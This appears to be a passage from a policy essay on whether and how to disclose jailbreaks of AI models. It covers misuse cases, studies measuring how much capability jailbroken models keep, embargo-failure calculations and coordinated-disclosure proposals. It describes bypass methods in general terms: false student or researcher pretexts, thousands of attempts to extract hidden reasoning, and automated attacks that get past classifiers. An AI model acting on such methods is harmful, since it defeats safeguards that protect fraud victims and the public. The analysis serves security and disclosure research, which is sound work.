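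In another case, a company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the supposed singles, and at least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks. The company's instructions looked like ordinary role-play and did not mention the fraud, so Claude almost never refused. A buyer who supplied Russia's defence industry likewise sent requests for quotes and suppliers that each looked harmless on their own. The third link is missing in both cases because the users didn't have to overcome a refusal.

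Well-resourced groups can also develop jailbreaks privately. One AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's abilities sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic blocked the vast majority, and the lab then used the few methods that worked on a larger scale. A hobbyist's post would add little to a search of that size.

Google has reported that some users relied on simpler, private methods. One user found a pretext that Gemini accepted by trial and error, and used it for several weeks to get help with phishing and hacking. Other users Google caught had posed as students or researchers. Such pretexts are so obvious that many people probably invent them independently.

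Published jailbreak prompts could still reach criminals through a seller. In February 2026, Google described underground services that resell access to jailbroken commercial models. A seller could build such a service around a prompt copied from GitHub, and customers would not know where it came from. Investigators would need the seller's files to trace the harm to the original post.

### How good a jailbroken answer is

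A model that stops refusing may still give a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a jailbreak costs. Few people can judge whether weapon instructions are any good, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. They define the jailbreak tax as

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

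BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model gets right. JailUtil is the share of the questions it answers that the jailbroken model gets right. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%.

They also reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which triggered a model's real refusals. To rule out confusion from the strange wording, they rewrote the same problems about unicorns and other harmless things, and kept only those the model could still solve.

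Of the eight types of jailbreak tested, some barely reduced the model's accuracy, while in the worst case it fell by 92% even though the model had stopped refusing. An attack success rate that counts every answer as a success can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. But the models tested, versions of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024.

The loss of capability caused by jailbreaks has since shrunk. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice tests that mostly covered biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length, and the jailbroken model still outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every test. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks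 making a model less capable.

In their results, jailbreaks that add more text tend to reduce accuracy more, which should hurt the long role-plays popular on hobbyist forums. But on the more capable models, the role-play and similar jailbreaks they examined closely reduced accuracy by less than 10%, so a copied template won't necessarily ruin the answer. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and hobbyists' prompts may do worse.

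The template also has to get past the classifiers, and nearly all the jailbreaks in the study failed to do so reliably. The strongest was an automated attack that got 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Such an attack takes far more technical work than pasting text from Reddit, but someone who has done the work could publish the result.

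Multiple-choice tests are also easier than a long project. In an early test where the model had to carry out a task itself, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. This loss of performance may therefore hinder a hacker who needs hundreds of correct steps much more than someone who wants one fact.

### What novices gain, and what else they could use

A correct answer from a jailbroken model doesn't show that the jailbreak gave the user any new capability. To measure the gain, researchers would have to give similar novices the same difficult task, some with a jailbroken model and others with a search engine and the best open-weight models, and compare their results. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether an internet search would have provided the same help.

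Anthropic's investigators tried to judge this in one real case, in which a researcher outside the US used Claude for work on making bird flu infect mammals more easily. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm. Its classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, which the company estimates provided mainly clerical help. The case is weak evidence about novices because this researcher was already trained, but it shows that a substitute model can be much worse than the one it replaces.

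Anthropic is confident that its 2025 models could not have given meaningful help to an expert doing dangerous biology, but it says its tests can no longer show whether this is true of its current models. The same jailbreak text may therefore be dangerous on this year's model even if it was nearly harmless on last year's.

Criminals do use substitutes, as Pliny has argued. Trim's guide recommends several other models to use when Claude refuses, including an open-weight one with its refusals removed. Another platform served biology researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate, and it automatically switched to a more permissive competitor for the requests that Claude would refuse.

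But both still went to the trouble of using Claude, though they could easily have used an open-weight model for everything. Trim used a Claude model for the most important part of the product and a cheaper alternative to write up the results. Both evidently thought the leading model was better. Their choice does not show how much better, and habit or marketing may explain part of it.

Weaker models could also catch up with Claude. Anthropic found that companies are training their own models on millions of Claude's answers, and its research suggests that this can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards. If those models become good enough and are free to download, keeping a Claude jailbreak private will prevent less harm than it does now.

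### What software researchers could count

Researchers have measured how attacks on ordinary software flaws change after disclosure. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) used records of when files arrived on 11 million computers that ran security software. Once analysts knew that a file exploited a certain flaw, Bilge and Dumitraş could check whether that file had appeared before the flaw became public.

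"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of cyberattacks, identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before they were publicly disclosed, including 11 that were not previously known to have been exploited this early. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these findings, because attackers had known about the flaws for months before publication, as Rauch suspected in 1999, but far more attackers exploited them afterward. The earlier timing model gives limits below which immediate publication does less harm, and an increase anywhere near the maximum would exceed all of them.

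The study has limits even for software. It covers flaws that attackers already knew about, and the 100,000 figure is the largest increase, not a typical one. Disclosure often comes with a patch, which attackers can study to work out the flaw, so the rise cannot be attributed to published exploits alone.

No comparable public data series exists for jailbreaks. Security companies have software on millions of customers' computers, whereas each AI developer sees only the conversations on its own service, and no developer sees those on privately run open-weight models. Known malicious files are also easier to recognise because copies are identical, whereas people reword jailbreaks and someone has to judge whether each answer was harmful.

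Usage records are also short-lived. Microsoft keeps prompts and images from its OpenAI service for up to 30 days, and some approved customers can opt out. If a jailbreak circulates privately for four months before appearing on Reddit, the company may have already deleted the records of its early use. A retrospective study like Bilge and Dumitraş's would then be impossible unless the developer had counted those uses before deleting the records.

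To fill this gap, developers would need to release counts, not conversations. For each major jailbreak, the most useful would be:

- the dates on which it first appeared in the logs and in public;
- how many accounts tried it each day, before and after publication;
- how many of them got a harmful answer, and on what subject;
- how many switched to another jailbreak after the fix.

Developers would also need the same figures for jailbreaks that finders reported privately. Otherwise, a rise might only mean that more people were using the model.

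Even a huge rise in a jailbreak's use after publication could overstate the harm the post added. Suppose that ten accounts a day use a jailbreak before someone posts it, and 10,000 do so afterwards. If 99% of the newcomers are just curious, about 100 have harmful plans. If 90 of those would otherwise have found another method, the thousandfold rise in use means that about ten more people a day get harmful help because of the post. The resulting harm could be minor or catastrophic, depending on what those ten people want to do.

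Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. These figures would help to compare developers, but without counts from before and after publication, they would not show whether posting a jailbreak led more people to misuse it.

### Why incident and court records are quiet

An incident usually reaches a public database only after someone has noticed the harm, connected it to AI and told a journalist or published a report. A woman whose photograph was edited with AI, for example, may not know that the image exists. Even when an incident is recorded, tracing the jailbreak to a particular post takes further investigation, which the victim has little reason to pay for.

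Courts seldom need to know where a defendant got a prompt either, because a prosecutor can prove fraud or assault without it. Microsoft investigated Storm-2139 in detail because the group was using its customers' keys and its computers, but it left the prompts and images out of its filings to stop them from spreading. That was sensible, but outsiders can't compare the prompts with those on public forums as a result. Anthropic likewise withheld institutions' names and details of the techniques in its biology cases.

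The lack of known cases is stronger evidence for some harms than for others. After a chemical attack with many victims, police would search the attacker's devices and journalists would ask about chatbots, so the lack of a known case is reasonable evidence that published jailbreaks have not yet led to one. For sexual images, phishing and small frauds, it is very weak evidence, because most victims never learn how the offender did it.

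### Benefits that would have to be subtracted

Published jailbreaks also help defenders. Piet and colleagues trained their detector on publicly shared prompts. Researchers outside the big companies can do such work only if they have access to the prompts. Security companies also learn from criminals' posts. Maor could warn about Trim's methods because Trim had described them on a forum.

Counting the injuries these benefits have prevented is as hard as counting the injuries the harms have caused. A detector's test score does not measure how many crimes it stopped. Developers also learn about jailbreaks from other sources. Google strengthened Gemini and its classifiers after finding the false pretext in its own investigation, and Zhu and colleagues got many of their jailbreaks from Anthropic's private bounty and government testers. Publication therefore mostly benefits outsiders and developers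 who would not otherwise have heard about the flaw, and they would still get much of that benefit if publication were delayed.

### Small so far, or mostly unseen

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the view that the harm is small. It predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and warns that many claims rest on worst cases instead of demonstrated use. The Decoder mentions researchers who think chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find. Anthropic's cases also support this view for its best-protected models. None of the misuse Anthropic described involved Fable 5 or the related Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

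That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also escape the monitoring that would reveal it. People who study misuse directly also think it is growing. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. Small Wars Journal cites research by Broekaert and Webber that found terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025.

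Stolen keys, private methods and harmless-looking requests could account for the whole rise in misuse, so the rise doesn't show that published jailbreaks are causing more of it. The better reason for concern is that jailbroken models now lose less of their ability, while the models themselves can do more. For serious attacks, the public record is consistent with published jailbreaks having done little harm so far, but most of that record concerns models whose best answers were less useful to an attacker than those of current models.

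## Whether coordinated disclosure can work when many finders will not wait

Coordinated disclosure relies on five conditions: the finder is willing to wait, somebody is responsible for a fix, a fix is possible, nobody else is likely to find the flaw during the embargo, and everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. A jailbreak that anybody can assemble from well-known tricks fails most of these conditions, while one that takes skilled testers weeks to find comes much closer to meeting them.

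### Testing the conditions on jailbreaks

Many hobbyists refuse to wait, out of protest or for the credit, but some finders do wait, even when the jailbreak is mild. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle with one jailbreak each. CERT/CC began notifying developers on 6 March and published on 25 April, 50 days later, although it considered each jailbreak low severity on its own. It is unclear whether either finder was a hobbyist.

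A company that runs its own model can change it, but may not accept that a jailbreak is a flaw it has to fix. An embargo has little point if nobody has agreed to work on a fix. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that Kuzsmar's finding was a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, though it promised to keep improving its protections. In a similar case, the Zero Day Initiative (2023), which passes outside researchers' findings on to vendors, reported a way around a model's restrictions on describing people or things in pictures. The vendor replied that its bounty did not cover this type of flaw and that it would forward the report to the right team. The Zero Day Initiative published about a week later.

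Developers can usually block a reported jailbreak, though not all its variants. Whether that protects anyone depends on how many other jailbreaks the model has. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give a range for two leading models that includes 200 universal jailbreaks. If a model has that many, fixing one leaves an attacker 199 to choose from, so even an embargo that nobody breaks achieves very little. An embargo achieves much more for a model protected by classifiers like Anthropic's newer ones, where testers rarely find a serious weakness and fixing one could set an attacker back by months.

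Several hobbyists may well arrive at the same prompt independently, because they start from the same public templates and try them on a new model within hours of its release. The number of jailbreaks also affects rediscovery. When a model has hundreds, two people searching at random would probably find different ones. Nobody seems to have measured how often hobbyists find the same one.

When a jailbreak technique is already public, it does not matter whether others would rediscover it. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, used widely known ways of framing a request, so the researcher did not notify the companies before publication. That seems reasonable, since an embargo cannot keep a published technique secret. The researcher still withheld the exact prompts, judging that a precise template could help attackers more than it helped research.

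The last condition, that everyone who knows keeps quiet, can fail even if nobody breaks a promise. On 30 April 2026, Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a Linux kernel flaw later known as Dirty Frag. The embargo was due to end on 12 May. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reports that an unrelated third party published an exploit on 7 May, and that Kim released the full details the same day. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, took responsibility for at least one of the exploits in circulation. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* quotes the developer as saying, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into." Without knowing about the embargo, SiCk had read a fix that a maintainer had already added to the public code, worked out what it repaired and written an exploit.

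AI developers have an advantage here because when Anthropic or OpenAI changes a classifier, the change does not appear in public code. Outsiders can notice only that a prompt has stopped working, and they learn little from that unless they already had the prompt.

### How an embargo weakens as finders multiply

Suppose that *n* other people find the same jailbreak during the embargo, and that each of them publishes it with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do, and the embargo holds, is

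(1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each finder publishes (*p*) | 1 other finder | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Even if nine in ten finders are patient, the embargo will probably fail once seven of them have the jailbreak.

Whether an embargo holds depends mostly on the least patient finders. Suppose eight professional testers and two hobbyists find the same jailbreak, and each professional has a 2% chance of publishing it while each hobbyist has an 80% chance. The probability that all the professionals stay silent is 0.98^8, or 85%, but the probability that both hobbyists do is 0.2², or 4%. The embargo therefore holds only about 3% of the time. If better terms halved the hobbyists' chance of publishing to 40%, it would hold 31% of the time, which is a large improvement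 but still means it would usually fail. If the jailbreak were too difficult for hobbyists to find, the embargo would hold 85% of the time.

The length of an embargo also matters, because a longer one gives more people time to find the jailbreak. If a new person finds it every ten days and each has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that nobody publishes during the embargo is 13% for a 90-day embargo (nine finders) and 51% for a 30-day embargo (three finders).

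The formula probably overestimates the chance that hobbyists will keep an embargo, because their decisions are not independent. Someone who thinks others are close to the same discovery has more reason to post first, so *p* is likely to rise with *n*. The formula also leaves out people who find the jailbreak and quietly use it. They don't break the embargo, but it no longer protects their victims.

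A private report still helps the developer even if another finder publishes the jailbreak before the embargo ends. If that happens on day 20, the developer has had 20 days to prepare a defence.

### Software embargoes are getting shorter

Maintainers of ordinary software already face a rising *n*, because many researchers now point similar AI models at the same code. Jeremy Stanley coordinates reports of flaws in OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services. In April 2026 he told other maintainers that he was tempted to stop working on AI-found flaws under embargo, since others could easily find them too. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, gave three practical reasons for handling such reports in public: the flood of private reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes, developers were pasting secret flaws into public AI services to get help with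 fixes, and many more volunteers could help with a public report.

The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) said in the same discussion that different groups were reporting the same bug within the few days it took to merge a fix. Another kernel maintainer, Tarreau (2026), increasingly treated AI-found flaws as already public, and Coopersmith (2026) pointed to similar views among people who maintain the internet's name servers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now says that anyone who finds a bug with AI's help must treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

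Some of Stanley's colleagues disagreed. They replied that AI searches are slow and expensive, and that somebody else could find any flaw given enough time and money, so the possibility proves little. A company account called ROI AI (2026), which had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, said that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. It was also disappointed that OpenStack had made one of its serious findings public. All of this is testimony from people with a stake in the process, not a count of duplicates. Stanley settled on a milder policy of avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary.

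Anthropic is keeping embargoes but shortening them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut the usual 90-day embargo to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. If a maintainer doesn't respond, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic's reasons are that AI can now help write fixes and that a bug one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. It says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures.

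Shorter deadlines do not guarantee faster repairs. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic is still holding reports of serious flaws that have passed the old 90-day limit, and is giving the affected software's maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

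These changes reflect an important argument for full disclosure, which Rauch made in 1999, that the honest reporter is often not the only person who knows about a flaw. Maintainers who once planned around months of secrecy now agree. But the changes don't mean that a finder should publish everything at once. Anthropic still reports flaws privately first, and shortens the deadline to as little as seven days only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Under the kernel's rule, reporters should describe an AI-found bug in public but withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers it, and give it to maintainers privately if they ask.

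The reproducer for a jailbreak is the prompt, so a hobbyist who followed the kernel's rule would announce that a jailbreak exists and send the prompt only to the developer.

Stanley's argument about volunteers is weaker for jailbreaks, because only Anthropic's staff can change the classifiers that protect Claude, whereas any capable programmer can offer OpenStack a patch. The argument for shorter embargoes is stronger. A developer can train a classifier on a few examples, so 30 days should be enough for most reported jailbreaks. Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks of its own models don't promise finders a date after which they can publish. Since Anthropic sets a disclosure deadline for others, a hobbyist could reasonably ask it to accept the same one.

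### When one jailbreak affects several companies

Kuzsmar's jailbreak worked on eight companies' services and Liddle's on seven. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. The first five got 50 days' notice before publication, Meta 38 and X only 17. CERT/CC listed no date for notifying Microsoft, whose Copilot was also affected.

CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it published only DeepSeek's statement and listed the status of the other six companies it had notified as unknown. Readers therefore could not tell which services were still vulnerable on the day the techniques became public. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published three months earlier, concerned a single product, so CERT/CC had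 only one company to wait for.

Each additional company told about a jailbreak also adds people who could leak it. If each of eight companies has a 2% chance of leaking it, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will, not counting the risk that someone else rediscovers it. Because the companies compete, a developer that has fixed its own model may not mind if a rival's is still vulnerable. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The finder usually has to contact each company separately, and some NDAs may forbid even that.

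Coordinating fixes is easier for jailbreaks than for software flaws in one respect. A software company that releases a patch before the others are ready can reveal the flaw, as the public fix for Dirty Frag did. An AI developer can block a jailbreak on its own servers without showing anyone how. The fastest developers can therefore protect their services in the first week, and waiting for the slowest one delays only publication, not their fixes. This advantage does not apply to open-weight models.

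### Three views of what coordination can achieve

Coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks can be worthwhile without almost everyone taking part. A developer that hears privately about half of the serious jailbreaks is better off than one that learns about all of them from X. The most pessimistic view is that coordination is unworkable because too many people find jailbreaks, too many of them publish, and the repairs don't last. This is largely right about the role-play templates that hobbyists rewrite and repost, because the developer would often already know what a private report contained.

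A second view is that coordination can work for the few jailbreaks that are severe, even if hobbyists never join in. Few people can find a jailbreak that defeats strong classifiers and gives real help with a weapon, so *n* is small. Many of those people test models for a living and have contracts and reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to publish early. Both numbers in the formula then make the embargo more likely to hold.

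Severe jailbreaks don't always come from professionals. Anyone could enter Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge, and four participants beat it. Hobbyists also can't always tell how severe a finding is. Someone who tests a prompt by asking for a drug recipe may not know that it also works for questions about pathogens, and would rightly be reluctant to check.

Optimists think better terms would bring many hobbyists into coordinated disclosure. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know about existing ways to report them, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The team believes this lack of awareness contributes to a culture in which people post jailbreaks on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six flaws in Microsoft software as an example of what happens when vendors make legal threats or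 go back on their commitments.

The optimistic view has not been tested directly, because no leading developer has yet offered payment, a fixed publication date and freedom from an NDA in the same programme. The earlier calculation suggests that such terms would help most with the severe minority of jailbreaks. If 20 hobbyists find the same easy jailbreak, persuading half of them to wait will not save the embargo, but if only one hobbyist finds a dangerous one, persuading that person may be enough. A developer that wants to protect embargoes on severe jailbreaks therefore needs to take hobbyists into account.

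### One form for every developer

Several proposals aim to make reporting easier. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants in a 2024 workshop on testing by outsiders called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings. Shayne Longpre and others developed these ideas in a 2025 paper. The same circle of researchers had already argued for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. That protection would probably appeal more than the other proposals to hobbyists who object to a developer's rules, provided it covered jailbreaking and protected them from account bans as well as lawsuits.

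FLARE-AI, a free online tool, implements part of the plan. The finder fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all, and the tool turns the answers into a standard report. It suggests which developers, databases and public bodies should receive the report, and the finder decides whether to send it to any of them. The finder can also download the report anonymously without sending it, and the tool doesn't store a copy.

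Finders can report a flaw to CERT/CC through VINCE, its platform for coordinating repairs between companies. CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with every affected company. They can also publish a notice about the flaw, which is how Kuzsmar and Liddle got public credit.

FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, was still a demonstration when it opened on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Longpre and colleagues had consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the design, but they left the question of whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs to later research.

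A hobbyist protesting a safeguard might like that the tool offers anonymity, which only three of the 12 systems in the survey did, and requires no NDA. But the tool pays nothing, and it exists to get flaws repaired, which someone who objects to a safeguard does not want. Its definition of a flaw is broad enough that a hobbyist could perhaps report a safeguard for blocking harmless work. If developers acted on such reports, people with that complaint would have a reason to use the tool.

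### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over more of the process. It would accept jailbreaks all year and grade them by a standard that all the leading developers helped write. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would credit the finder, pay them a bounty from a fund the developers contributed to, and help them publish.

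Nobody has set up this clearinghouse, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as an early step toward one. In the meantime, they ask developers to let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and to let an independent expert hear appeals about how severe a flaw is.

This proposal offers hobbyists more than any of the others. It combines money, credit and an end date, and no single company could suppress a finding. It would partly meet Pliny's demand that contributors eventually see the results of their work, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers.

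The clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. This is an obstacle because Pliny and many others work under pseudonyms, and some fear bans. There are good reasons to check identity before paying someone or discussing weapons with them, but the clearinghouse could keep names from the developers, or accept anonymous reports and require identification only from people who want the bounty. To attract protesters, it could also publish how often each company's safeguards block harmless requests, alongside the jailbreak figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave already want it to release.

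### Sharing between companies

Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared whole collections of jailbreaks, and announced plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum. It did not report how many jailbreaks members had exchanged or how quickly anybody had fixed them. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

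The agreement is between companies, so a hobbyist can't take part directly. It could still answer one of the hobbyists' practical objections, that a private report reaches only one developer. A finder would have more reason to email OpenAI if OpenAI promised to pass the jailbreak on to the other members and confirm that it had done so. But a private collection shared among the largest companies is nearly the opposite of the open collection that some people want. They would probably want the Forum to commit to publishing the jailbreaks after a delay and naming their finders.

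### Announcing a jailbreak without the prompt

Another approach is to announce that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. Google's Project Zero began doing this for software in 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. Willis (2025) promised that the team would withhold technical details and anything else likely to help someone find the flaw.

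MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, applied a stricter rule to jailbreaks in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models with known types of jailbreak. Across the 11 jailbreaks counted, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons published its general method, an overall grade for each model and average results for each type of attack, but withheld the prompts, the code and even the names of the particular jailbreaks. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions.

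Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They were especially cautious because nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model at once. They were also concerned that a developer that knew the test prompts could train its model to pass them without making it safer in general, but this concern does not apply to an ordinary finder.

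The MLCommons results show that researchers can tell the public a lot about weak safeguards without publishing a prompt. But readers have to trust MLCommons and the people it consulted. Before publication, it showed outside experts its preliminary results and disclosure plans, and a member organisation reviewed how the team had implemented the attacks. A lone hobbyist has no such institution to vouch for a claim, so a screenshot on X convinces few people.

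A cryptographic commitment may be part of the solution. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) proposes using one to prove that confidential test records have not changed. A program turns a text into a short code. Changing a single character of the text changes the code completely, and nobody can practically recover a long, unpredictable text from its code. A hobbyist could post the code on the day of the discovery and the prompt after the embargo. Anyone could then recompute the code and confirm who had the prompt first. The code doesn't prove that the jailbreak worked, so an independent tester such as the proposed clearinghouse would have to confirm that.

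An announcement may also encourage other people to look for the same jailbreak. If it raised the number of other finders from three to six, and each had a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that the embargo held would fall from 73% to 53%. The announcement should therefore name the model, the date and the kind of harm, but give no hint of the technique.

Hobbyists who want credit or want the public to see that a safeguard has failed can get most of what an immediate post offers by announcing the jailbreak right away and setting a public date for releasing the prompt. They can embarrass the company on the first day and prevent it from hiding the failure. MLCommons's own rule would not satisfy them, because it sets no date for releasing its prompts. An announcement also would not satisfy someone who is protesting the restriction itself and wants other people to be able to get around it that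 day.
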